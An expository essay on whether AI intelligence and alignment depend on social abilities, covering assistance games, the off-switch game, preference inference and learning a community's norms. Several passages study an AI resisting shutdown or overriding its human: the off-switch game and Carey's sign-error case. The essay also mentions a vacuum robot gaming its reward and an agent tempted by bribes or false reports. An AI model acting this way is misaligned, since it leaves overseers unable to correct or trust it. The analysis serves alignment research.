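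Chimpanzees are a harder case for Davidson's claim that belief requires language. They go after contested food only when a dominant rival can't see it, and they solved as many of Herrmann and colleagues' physical problems as the children did. If chimpanzees have beliefs, Davidson is wrong. If they don't, a creature can find hidden food and outwit a rival without beliefs in his sense, so his argument places no limit on what a machine without beliefs could do.

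Suppose a machine explores a distant planet alone. It predicts ice under a hill, but drills and finds rock. It compares the result with its prediction, relies less on the sensor that gave the wrong reading and plans to test other places on its map where that sensor may have been wrong. Davidson could reply that the machine merely changes state, and that it is its makers who call the prediction a mistake. But the machine also represents its map as something that may not match the ground, and it is difficult to see what a second machine would add to its understanding of error. A second machine could view the hill from the other side, but the first could drive there itself. Kripke's reading allows that the machine follows rules, as it does for Crusoe, because people can judge its calculations by their own standards.

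The example does not settle what the machine's states are about, which is the question triangulation was meant to answer. People also designed the machine and gave it the concepts of ice and rock, so it isn't an example of a mind without a society.

### Whether machines must take the same path

Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues at DeepMind applied the empirical argument to AI in "A social path to human-like artificial intelligence" (2023). They argued that learning algorithms had become so good at absorbing data that the bottleneck was shifting to producing new data worth learning from. An agent alone in an unchanging environment eventually runs out of things to learn. With other agents around, whenever one improves, the rest have something new to deal with. Their examples include programs that mastered StarCraft II, a strategy game, by training in populations. AlphaZero fits this idea in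 a limited way, because each version was a harder opponent for the next.

Some critics think that AI researchers overlook social life because of how they define their goal. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that calling something "intelligent" both describes it and expresses approval, so any definition of general AI includes a judgement about what is worth doing. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar propose testing whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want a wider public to help decide what machine intelligence should be. Their argument is a good reason not to treat any definition as neutral, including Legg and Hutter's formula, but it doesn't show that a system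 has to live socially to meet one. A system might still need social skills to meet OpenAI's definition, because much economically valuable work involves dealing with people.

The main objection to the empirical argument is that machines need not become intelligent the way humans did. People have short lives and learn from others slowly, by watching and talking, whereas a program can practise for the equivalent of centuries and then be copied perfectly, with everything it has learned. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) wants researchers to model general intelligence on living creatures, yet holds that agents could be generally intelligent in infinitely many ways. His list of the components they need includes perception, memory and internal drives, but no social ability.

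Some modelling work also supports this view. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* concludes that social learning develops among agents with an intermediate amount of information, because agents with very little are not worth copying and agents with a great deal hardly need to copy anyone. Humans seem to be an exception, since they are very capable but still learn most things from others. The paper suggests this may be because people keep changing their own environment.

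The objection is convincing against the claim that machines need shared intentionality. Nothing in the experiments with infants suggests that a program which can copy another's memory must first learn to share its attention. The objection is less convincing against cumulative culture, as the manioc example shows. Knowledge about slow poisoning takes a long time to acquire because the harm takes years to appear, and a faster computer doesn't make it appear sooner. Much of medicine and engineering is like this. A machine that started from nothing would have to repeat many of the trials or get the results from people. It could do without inherited knowledge more easily in chess and formal mathematics, where a program can check its own answers quickly.

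### Large models as cultural technologies

Language models learn from what people have written. In "Large AI models are cultural and social technologies" (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue that this makes it misleading to think of the models as developing into intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, and a language model summarises what many people have written. On this account, a model is a source of information about other minds, much like a library, rather than an agent that might understand them.

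The comparison to a library fits a model that has only learned to predict text. It fits less well once the model has made its own discoveries through reinforcement learning, as AlphaProof did with its proofs, because a library can't discover things by trial and error. A system can also be both a cultural technology and an agent, just as a translator carries ideas between two cultures and also has their own aims. Farrell and colleagues explain where a model's knowledge comes from, but that doesn't show what the model can do with it.

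### Several voices in one model

Evans also co-wrote *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The paper proposes that these models reason well partly because the working resembles a discussion among people who disagree.

They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models and to ordinary models, and had another language model look for signs of conversation in the written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was about 35 percentage points more likely to ask and answer its own questions than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same base, and about 21 points more likely to switch perspective. Both comparisons are adjusted for the length of the reasoning. The judging model was good at telling how many people had spoken in transcripts of real debates with the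 names removed, but this doesn't show that a text written by one model contains several speakers.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the conversational style causes better answers by changing a smaller model's internal activity while it worked on an arithmetic puzzle. Strengthening a feature that responds to words such as "Oh!" in conversation raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and weakening it reduced accuracy to 23.8 per cent. But strengthening a random conversational feature helped only about four percentage points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one, so most of the gain came from something particular to the "Oh!" feature. That feature marks surprise, and strengthening it also made the model check its results much more often. The model may have improved because it was checking its results more, whether or not it was simulating anyone.

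Kim and colleagues also trained a small model on the puzzle and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and it increasingly questioned and contradicted itself. Models first trained on written dialogues improved faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems. In one model family, the dialogue-trained model reached 40 per cent accuracy after 150 training steps, while the monologue-trained model reached 18 per cent. In the other family, a model trained on neither eventually caught up with the dialogue-trained model. All these training runs used small models, and most used a simple puzzle.

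The results are good evidence that writing out reasoning as a debate helps models reason, but weaker evidence that reasoning requires other minds. People often write down careful thinking as objections and replies, so a model trained on their writing could learn to do the same without representing any person who objects. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) warns against assuming that plausible language implies plausible reasoning, and the same caution applies to plausible disagreement. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the written reasoning comes from a simulated group or from one mind imagining a group.

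Groups of separate models don't automatically gain from discussion either. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites studies in which interacting models developed shared biases, or in which dense communication made them settle on scientific ideas too early.

### What training on human text supplies

Whether training on text satisfies the view depends on which argument for it is meant. Training on text largely gives a model what Henrich's argument requires, because text contains the results of many generations of trial and error, though it leaves out skills that people pass on by demonstration and never write down. The model didn't take part in those trials, but neither did a person who learns the results from a textbook, and people don't think less of the reader's knowledge for that. A model would take part in cumulative culture if it improved on what it had learned and others then built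 on the improvement, which Henrich's argument doesn't rule out.

Models that learn by predicting the next word in text have no partner or joint goal, yet they have acquired many abilities, including language, that Tomasello traces to joint activity in infancy. This is evidence against the view that every kind of mind requires shared intentionality. It is still compatible with Tomasello's account of humans, since the text exists only because people shared goals and taught one another.

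Davidson's condition is harder to meet by training on text. During this training, nobody responds to the model, and it never reacts to a table that someone else is also looking at. In a 1990 essay on Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, Davidson objected that words on a screen don't reveal how the machine's words connect with the world. An agent that works on a shared drive comes closer to meeting his condition. It and the office manager both respond to the same folder, and she can tell it that it archived the wrong folder. If Davidson was right, the agent could acquire beliefs through such exchanges, but not through its earlier training on text.

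## The view that alignment requires inferring people's intentions

Nobody can list everything they care about each time they ask for something. The manager who wants space on the shared drive doesn't mention the signed contracts or Priya's renders, and a longer instruction would still leave out other things. Some alignment researchers conclude that an agent can act as its principal wants only if it works out what the instruction omits. An agent that couldn't do this might still be very capable, but it would use its abilities to do things its principal didn't want.

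Writing the goal as a number to maximise doesn't solve the problem. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. The paper, co-written by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the best-known advocate of this view, recommends building machines that start out unsure of their purpose and learn it from people.

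In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), an edited conversation, the AI researcher Rohin Shah says that a system always needs some information about human preferences to do what people like. This weak version of the view is hard to dispute, but a designer can supply the information in advance. A script that deletes only old temporary files, for example, contains its designer's good guess about what people want and infers nothing itself. The stronger claim, that the agent itself must infer what people want, is plausible for agents whose tasks are too varied for a designer to foresee.

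### The assistance game

In an older method, inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches a person and infers what reward the person's behaviour maximises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two faults in using this method for alignment. First, a robot that adopted the reward of someone who wants coffee in the morning would want coffee itself, when it should want the person to have some. Second, the method assumes that people act as efficiently as they would if the robot weren't there, so it doesn't account for people changing their behaviour to teach the robot.

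Their alternative is a game with two players, a human and a robot. In each round, both see the state of the world and choose actions, which together affect what happens next. Both players then receive the same reward, whose size depends on θ (theta), a quantity that represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a prior, a set of probabilities for its possible values. They named this game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and many researchers now call it an assistance game.

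Since the reward is shared, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by revealing it. In one example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she made one of each instead, she would lose 0.02, but a robot that expected her to teach would make 50 of each, worth 50. To benefit, the robot has to treat her action as a message, much as a hearer does in Grice's account of meaning.

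### From an action to a goal

The agent on the shared drive is in the robot's position. It has to turn what the manager does into probabilities about what she wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that one rule covers many kinds of evidence:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(goal) × exp(β × value of the action under that goal)

The left side is the probability of a goal after the agent has seen the action, ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(goal) is the prior. Exp raises e, about 2.718, to the given power. A goal therefore becomes more probable if the action would serve it well. For each goal, the full rule also divides by the sum of the same exponential over every action the person could have taken, so an action is weak evidence for a goal if all the alternatives would have served it equally well.

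The parameter β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0, they choose at random and the agent learns nothing by watching. If β is very large, they almost always choose the best option, so a single action can nearly rule out a goal. Researchers call this model of choice Boltzmann rationality because the formula comes from statistical mechanics.

Jeon and colleagues apply the rule to spoken instructions, corrections and switching a robot off. Even a row of shoes by the front door is evidence of what someone wants, since someone took the trouble to line them up. But the agent also has to guess which options the person was choosing among. Leaving a folder where it is tells the agent about the manager's wishes only if she knew she could move it.

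### Whether to ask first

Suppose the manager's request to free up space could mean that she wants to keep every file still in use (goal A) or that she wants to delete all old files (goal B). The agent considers the two goals equally likely. Then it sees her set one old folder aside, which she would do with probability 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. (The rule gives these probabilities if β is about 1.4 and, under each goal, the better of her two options, moving the folder or leaving it, is worth 1 and the other is worth 0.) Multiplying each probability by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B, so the probability of A rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

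Deleting the old files is worth +10 under B and −100 under A, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking costs 1, because it interrupts her, but she will answer truthfully and the agent can then do what she wants. If q is the probability of B, the expected values are:

| Choice | Expected value | When q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete without asking | 10q − 100(1 − q) = 110q − 100 | −78 |
| Ask first | 10q − 1 | 1 |
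| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The agent should ask. Deleting without asking is better only if 110q − 100 is greater than 10q − 1, that is, if q exceeds 0.99. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of B should expect to lose 1 by deleting at once and to gain 8 by asking. The threshold is high because the loss from a mistaken deletion is a hundred times the loss from asking. If a backup reduced the loss from a mistaken deletion to 5, the threshold would fall to 0.8, so the same agent would ask less often about things it can undo.

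The agent's decision also depends on its estimate of β. Suppose the manager leaves the folder where it is. With β at 1.4, the probability of B rises to 0.8, and the agent still asks. An agent that assumed a β of 5 would put the probability at 0.993 and delete the files, even though the manager may have overlooked the folder. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating β is particularly harmful, and that an agent does better if it infers β along with the reward.

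### The off-switch game

An agent that asks the manager lets her decide, but it might still try to stop her from switching it off. An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to do so, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied this problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), in which a robot can act at once, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to benefit the human but is unsure whether its plan would.

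A rational human allows the plan if it benefits her and stops it otherwise, so waiting keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero. If the agent on the shared drive is 95 per cent sure of B, deleting at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, because she would stop the deletion in the other 5 per cent of cases. The advantage of waiting shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. It is 1 at 99 per cent, the same as the penalty for asking a question in the earlier example, and zero at complete certainty.

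This result depends on how the agent models the human. If it assumes she will switch it off with a fixed probability, whatever it plans to do, waiting is never better than the better of the two alternatives. Waiting can be the best choice only if her decision is evidence about what she wants. Advocates of this view therefore hold that understanding people is part of what makes an agent accept correction.

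But people make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a self-driving car shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone. On the shared drive, an agent that is 95 per cent sure of B does better to wait for the manager unless she decides wrongly more than about 34 per cent of the time. If it is 99 per cent sure, the limit falls to about 9 per cent. These figures assume that waiting is free and that she is equally likely to err under either goal. An agent that is completely certain has a reason to override her if there is any chance she will decide wrongly.

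Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because it would then not know which plan to propose. The game also makes the human's decision the only source of information about what she wants. With another source, the agent might disable the switch, learn what she wants from that source and then decide. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a stage in which the human first communicates her preferences. It finds that the agent never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, and that if she is fallible, the agent leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

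### What behaviour leaves open

The inference rule assumes that people tend to choose what serves their goals, which means β is positive. If the manager instead tended to choose what defeats her goals, the same calculation with a β of −1.4 would make the folder she set aside evidence for B. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observation alone can't rule out this seemingly absurd possibility.

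They divide a person into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, and any reward fits any behaviour if the planner is chosen to match. The manager's behaviour is equally compatible with her being competent and wanting to keep the files, with her wanting to lose them and being perfectly incompetent, and with her wanting nothing and acting as she does anyway. This holds even if the agent can already predict everything she does, so more data doesn't help.

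Occam's razor doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description, and show that reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to that length. The perfectly incompetent manager is therefore about as simple as the competent one. The manager who wants nothing is probably simpler than either, because a realistic description has to include many details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim informally and call it a conjecture.

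They still see "no reason for despair", because people constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and these judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Designers could build some of these assumptions into an agent. A positive β is one such assumption, but it is crude because it treats mistakes as random when many are systematic. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that a learned β can approximate many known biases. But according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), nobody can estimate β without an already known reward to calibrate against.

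Language models may learn many of the assumptions people share about each other from text, because people constantly explain one another's aims and errors in writing. So although Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a strong objection to learning what people want from behaviour alone, it is a much weaker objection to an agent that starts with some of these assumptions.

### When the agent's model is wrong

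Uncertainty makes an agent defer only if its model of what people might want is roughly right. Suppose a programming error gives goal A a prior of 0.1 per cent. When the manager sets the folder aside, the probability of A rises only to 0.4 per cent, so the agent is still more than 99 per cent sure of B and deletes the files.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case in which the human can't correct the system's error. The system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. There is also a 10 per cent chance that a sign error makes the system value the −50 outcome at +54. A system with this error prefers the risky action whatever the human wants, so nothing she tells it about her wishes can change its choice, and it ignores an order to shut down. In 5 per cent of all cases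 she loses 50 because of the error, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the best outcome is worth.

If the designers hard-code the system to obey a shutdown order, the human can do well by asking for the safe action and shutting the system down if it starts on the risky one, which gives her 0.9 on average. But the problem returns if the system can avoid situations where the button works. Carey concludes that the off-switch theorems can't replace a working button, because a button is meant for cases where everything else has failed, including the model the theorems assume is correct.

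*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes up this idea of separating safety from the task by giving the agent several rewards in strict order of priority. The safety rewards rank above the task reward and rule out interfering with the off switch, so the agent accepts shutdown even if it has badly misjudged what its principal wants from the task. If the approach works in practice, this part of alignment requires less understanding of people than the off-switch game suggests, though someone still has to specify what counts as interference.

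The agent can also be wrong about how a person communicates. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in games where a human and a robot share a reward, a robot that takes a teaching human's actions at face value does better than a robot that expects teaching from a human who isn't teaching. On the shared drive, it may be safer for the agent to assume that the manager only meant to move that one folder than to treat the move as a hint about the whole archive.

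### Whether preferences are the right target

The assistance game takes for granted that the manager has a fixed θ for the agent to discover. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that people have anything of the kind. A person facing a hard choice may not rank the options at all. Preferences also change as people learn, reflect and adapt to their circumstances, and an agent that maximises someone's current preferences may end up manipulating them. (Some researchers would rather build systems that don't model people, partly to avoid this danger.)

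A preference can also be unacceptable. If the manager wanted the renders gone out of spite towards Priya, an agent that inferred this perfectly and acted on it would be aligned with the manager but would wrong Priya. The game's θ could include concern for colleagues, but Priya would then count only as much as the manager cares about her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead meet the standards of their role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. They say a good assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants, helps with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, and respects the interests of others. They accept maximising an inferred reward in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people know how to weigh cost against quality. On a separate view of alignment, shared norms should fill the gaps in instructions, much as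 they do in contracts.

Their argument against treating preference satisfaction as the whole of alignment is convincing, but an assistant still has to infer intentions, because it needs to learn what each user prefers in order to help. They suggest giving assistants structured models of human decision-making as a theory of mind. On their view, the assistant would treat the wishes it infers as one consideration among several.

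### How today's assistants infer intent

Solving an assistance game for realistic tasks is hard. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most earlier attempts involved ten or fewer possible rewards, small grids and goals such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* trains an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where there are about 10^400 possible goals. This is a large advance, but Minecraft is still a simulated world with well-defined actions.

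Commercial assistants learn about people differently. They first learn from text, which teaches them a great deal about what people usually mean. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters choose the better of two answers. A second model learns to score answers so that the raters' choices become as probable as possible under the Boltzmann rule. With β at 1, the usual assumption, raters should prefer an answer that scores one point higher about 73 per cent of the time. The developers then train the assistant to give high-scoring answers.

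Treating every comparison as equally reliable can let the raters' biases into the scores. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β between comparisons, so that judgements likely to be biased count for less.

The explicit inference in this method is about the raters, and it ends before the assistant interacts with the manager. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than report what they personally want, so in practice the method teaches the standards of a role. Some developers also put these standards in writing. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to consider a person's immediate request, the deeper goal behind it and the unstated standards that a good answer should meet.

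The assistant interprets the manager's request using everything it has learned, and a reasoning model may write out several possible readings before it acts. How reliably current models do this needs to be tested. But nothing in the training requires the assistant to assign probabilities to her goals or work out how useful a question would be. An agent in the assistance game asks because it is uncertain and a mistake would do serious harm, whereas a trained assistant asks if its training favoured asking in similar situations. If raters tended to prefer confident answers over clarifying questions, it may delete the files when it is far less than 99 per cent certain.

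## The view that alignment requires learning a community's norms

An agent that inferred the manager's wishes perfectly could still anger the whole office by deleting Priya's renders. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, argues that alignment therefore requires normative competence, the ability to learn a group's norms from its sanctions and adjust to them. She leaves open how intelligent an agent could be without this ability, but claims that such an agent would keep doing things the people around it reject, however well it understood its principal.

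### Gaps in contracts and instructions

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem among people. Ideally, a contract would settle what each side owes the other in every possible situation, but the parties can't foresee them all, and a court couldn't verify all the facts that matter. Even a simple promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday leaves some terms unstated. Neither side means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

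*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that the rewards designers give AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons that contracts do, and that better engineering won't close them all. In its main example, a worker and a robot each earn a reward for every box they carry across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't cover vases. The worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but she walks around it. She expects to lose money or her job if she breaks it, and she would feel ashamed. Lawyers call her duty not to break the vase an implied term of her contract.

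Dylan Hadfield-Menell also led the work on assistance games, in which the robot would have to find out how much its employer values the vase. The worker doesn't need to know this, because she knows how people in general would react in the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, nobody will mind a broken vase, unless the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. A built-in penalty for disturbing the room would therefore sometimes be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think common sense here is largely the ability to predict what a community will sanction. They conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will have to draw on this ability.

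Cases like the vase are no longer much of a problem. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers once worried about how a cleaning robot would know to throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. A language model can already distinguish the two, and its user can tell it to act as a human janitor would.

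This reply doesn't answer Hadfield's further argument that the norms that fill the gaps in contracts have gaps too. Norms are too general to settle hard cases, and they change. A model learns from text how people behaved up to a certain date, and it learns most about customs that many people wrote down. The custom at the design firm's second branch, where nobody deletes even duplicates from a folder with a colleague's name on it, may not be written down anywhere. Hadfield concludes that an agent has to work out the norms around it at the time it acts.

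### Why people enforce norms

Hadfield's account of what an agent has to learn about a community's norms comes from a model she published in 2012 with the political scientist Barry Weingast. They assume that people are self-interested and argue that a group of such people needs two things to maintain stable norms. The first is a shared classification of actions into those that deserve punishment and those that don't. The second is members who will punish violations that did not harm them personally. This third-party punishment includes mockery, criticism and refusing to deal with someone.

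Compliance then follows from self-interest. Suppose that breaking a norm would gain someone 10 points, and being punished would lose them 50. If the chance of punishment is 30 per cent, the expected loss is 15 points, so they comply. If the chance drops to 10 per cent, the expected loss is 5 points, so they break the norm. The norm therefore depends on bystanders being willing to punish violations, and on everyone else believing that they will.

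Punishing someone takes effort and can cause trouble, and researchers disagree about why bystanders do it. People may have an innate taste for punishing wrongdoers, or groups may punish members who fail to punish. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that bystanders punish to show that they still support the group's order, which might otherwise collapse.

Bystanders must also punish the same things. In a small group, they can agree on what to punish through gossip and argument. Larger groups have more strangers and more disagreements, so they need a recognised body, such as a court, to decide doubtful cases. Hadfield and Weingast call anything that produces a shared classification of what is punishable a "classification institution". They argue that people will coordinate on its decisions only if those decisions are clear, stable and neutral, qualities that philosophers associate with the rule of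 law.

On this model, to determine whether an action is acceptable, an agent must predict both how the community would classify it and whether anyone would respond. A written rule that nobody enforces helps little with either prediction.

### The impartial spectator

An agent that only predicted punishment would misbehave whenever it expected none. Hadfield's remedy comes from Adam Smith, who wrote in 1759 that people judge their own conduct by imagining how a fair and well-informed observer would see it. For Smith, a moral person wants to avoid deserving blame, even for things nobody will discover.

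Hadfield and her co-authors separate normative competence from normative compliance, and in 2026 they defined both mathematically. An agent is competent to within ε (epsilon) if its average payoff across all the communities it might join, after sanctions, is at most ε below that of an agent that knew each community's norms from the beginning. The shortfall usually can't be zero, since some rules can be learned only by breaking them. Compliance depends only on how many more punishable actions the agent takes than a member who follows the norms, with later actions counting for less.

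Two agents at the second branch show the difference. One deletes a duplicate from a colleague's folder, notices the curt replies and never does it again. It ends up with one violation and a payoff slightly below the ideal. The other deletes duplicates only when the logs can't show who did it. It loses no payoff, so it is perfectly competent, but its violations keep adding up.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers might get an agent to comply with norms by having it subtract something from its reward whenever it predicts that people would judge an action wrong. The penalty would work like the guilt and shame that children develop, which make them feel bad about a violation before anyone responds. But this penalty is part of a designed reward, and their own argument implies that designed rewards have gaps. If the agent mispredicts people's judgement in some unusual case, the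 penalty will be wrong too.

### An agent that chooses suppliers

Hadfield and her co-authors developed the position with the example of an AI agent that buys for a large retailer. The agent chooses among perhaps thousands of suppliers for hundreds of products, so people can't check every decision. Its instructions are to consider price, quality and whether a supplier keeps its promises.

A local elected official then writes to urge the retailer to drop a certain supplier. The official might object because the supplier uses unfair labour practices, or because it opposed the official's re-election. Another supplier is accused of not paying its taxes, and it matters whether the accusation comes from a court or from social media users. A third has delivered late and wants another chance. It might offer a lower price, which is ordinary bargaining. It might instead offer to file a false safety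 report about the retailer's competitor, or to send money to the agent's own crypto wallet.

The retailer's preferences don't settle these cases. It might profit from the false report, and the official's goodwill may be worth more than one supplier. A list of norms wouldn't settle all of them either. If a supplier's salesperson sends emails that insult a racial group, one community may expect the retailer to stop buying, while another may think that an employee's opinions shouldn't affect a commercial decision. Hadfield and her co-authors want the agent to find out which community it is in, and they don't take a position on which one is right.

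They also think that even an agent with considerable normative competence and built-in democratic norms would struggle with these cases alone. They propose new bodies in which citizens' panels or juries would write standards for AI agents, label example cases and answer an agent's queries while it works. For instance, a retailers' trade association could set one up to rule on political pressure. The more questions such a body answers, the less the agent must infer from curt replies and lost customers, though it still has to recognise when a case is doubtful enough to ask about.

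### Silly rules

In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a norm a "silly rule" if following it has no direct effect on anyone else's welfare, as with many dress codes. They stress that such rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

One example is an AI system that learns to make arrows by watching the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a fire and keep the finished arrows warm. Ethnographers who joined nine hunting trips counted 402 arrows, but the men used only nine and shot most of the game with a shotgun. A system that inferred the purpose of an arrow would sensibly skip smoking the feathers. Its arrows would be good for hunting, but making them that way would break a norm. One Awá man already makes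 his arrows differently, very long and with bright feathers, and the others mock him and treat the arrows as a sign that he is no longer properly Awá.

A system that treated all norms alike would compromise on safety as readily as on dress codes when it couldn't comply with everything, whereas people would want it to give up the dress code first. It would also expect speed limits to vary between places as arbitrarily as dress codes do.

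Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then asked why groups keep rules that take effort and bring no direct benefit. In their model, members of a group meet in pairs, and an outsider can break a rule at the expense of one of them. The other member is a bystander, and the outsider complies only if the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the potential victim gains 1 point when the outsider complies and loses 1 when he doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim's score doesn't change. Punishers also signal that they are punishers in every encounter, which slightly lowers their score.

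If a share θ of the members are punishers, an important encounter is worth θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1 to the potential victim. Leaving aside the signalling cost, belonging to the group is worthwhile when more than half of the members are punishers. Members don't know θ, so they estimate it from the bystanders they meet and leave for good if the group no longer seems worthwhile. Silly rules add encounters without reducing the number of important ones. If 90 per cent of a group's rules are silly, a member observes ten bystanders in the time it takes a member of a group without silly rules to observe one.

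The simulations used groups of 100 and varied how sure the members were. In a settled group, each member starts as if they had seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, so seeing one more non-punisher lowers their estimate of θ only from 0.60 to 0.59. After a shock to their confidence, each member starts as if they had seen 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers, and one more non-punisher lowers the estimate from 0.60 to 0.40.

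| Situation | Real share of punishers | Effect of more silly rules |
|---|---|---|
| Members are confident | 60% | Groups shrink and collapse more often as signalling gets more expensive |
| Members lose confidence without good reason | 60% | More groups survive, if signalling is cheap |
| Members lose confidence and punishers really are scarce | 40% | Groups collapse sooner, if signalling is cheap |

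After a groundless loss of confidence, about three quarters of the groups with 90 per cent silly rules lasted 250 time steps, with 50 members remaining on average. In groups with fewer silly rules, most members had left before numbers stabilised. Faster collapse is also a benefit when a group has too few punishers, because its members do better to leave.

The result depends on the assumption that a punisher enforces every rule. If people object when someone wears the wrong hat but ignore fraud, watching them enforce the dress code is misleading about how safe it is to trade with strangers. In the model, every member also has full knowledge of the rules, so it explains why silly rules might last but not how a newcomer would learn them.

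### Learning to enforce a taboo

In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021; journal version 2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had agents learn both to enforce norms and to comply with them. Eight agents at a time moved around a grid and ate coloured berries worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, and a hundred time steps after an agent ate it, every further berry it ate was worth only 1 point. The delay made it hard for the agent to learn which berry had caused the loss.

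Some populations had a taboo against eating the poisonous berry, some had a taboo that also covered a harmless berry, and some had no taboo. When an agent ate a taboo berry, it changed colour, which the other agents could see but it could not. Any agent could fire a beam at another. The target lost 35 points, and the shooter lost 20, or gained 15 overall if the target had broken the taboo. This resembles the system in medieval Iceland, where an official declared people outlaws and anyone could then take their property.

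Agents without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. With a taboo, they learned to punish violators first and to avoid the taboo berry later. Adding the silly rule about the harmless berry consistently reduced the time agents spent poisoned. Köster and colleagues' explanation is that chasing a violator is the same whatever the violation, so agents can practise it on a silly rule, whereas avoiding a berry requires knowing which one to avoid. Among populations with only the important rule, those that punished more early on were poisoned less later (a correlation of −0.79).

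The group as a whole benefited only modestly. Each justified punishment still lowered the group's total score by 20 points, and a second taboo led to more of these punishments at first. After correction for multiple comparisons, populations with the silly rule earned significantly more in only two of the ten training periods, both in the first half.

These agents had no built-in model of rules, violations or one another's beliefs. They learned to maintain a norm from pixels and points, so enforcing and obeying a norm doesn't always require a theory of mind. But the experimenters fixed the norm, marked the violators and rewarded the punishers, and the agents needed an enormous number of time steps to learn. An office assistant, by contrast, has to pick up a custom from a few ambiguous reactions. Tests of that ability in language models also use silly rules because, as *Reading the Room* (2026)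 explains, a model can't already know an arbitrary invented norm from its training.

### Appropriateness and thick values

Leibo and colleagues share much of Hadfield's picture but reject the word "alignment". They think it suggests that a society has a hidden common goal and that people disagree only because they misunderstand it. In their view, people never come to share goals, but they live together anyway because they have ways of preventing and settling conflicts. One of these is a shared sense of what is appropriate. They define a norm as behaviour encouraged by a society's customary pattern of approval and disapproval. Some norms are explicit and people can state them as rules, while others are implicit, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation.

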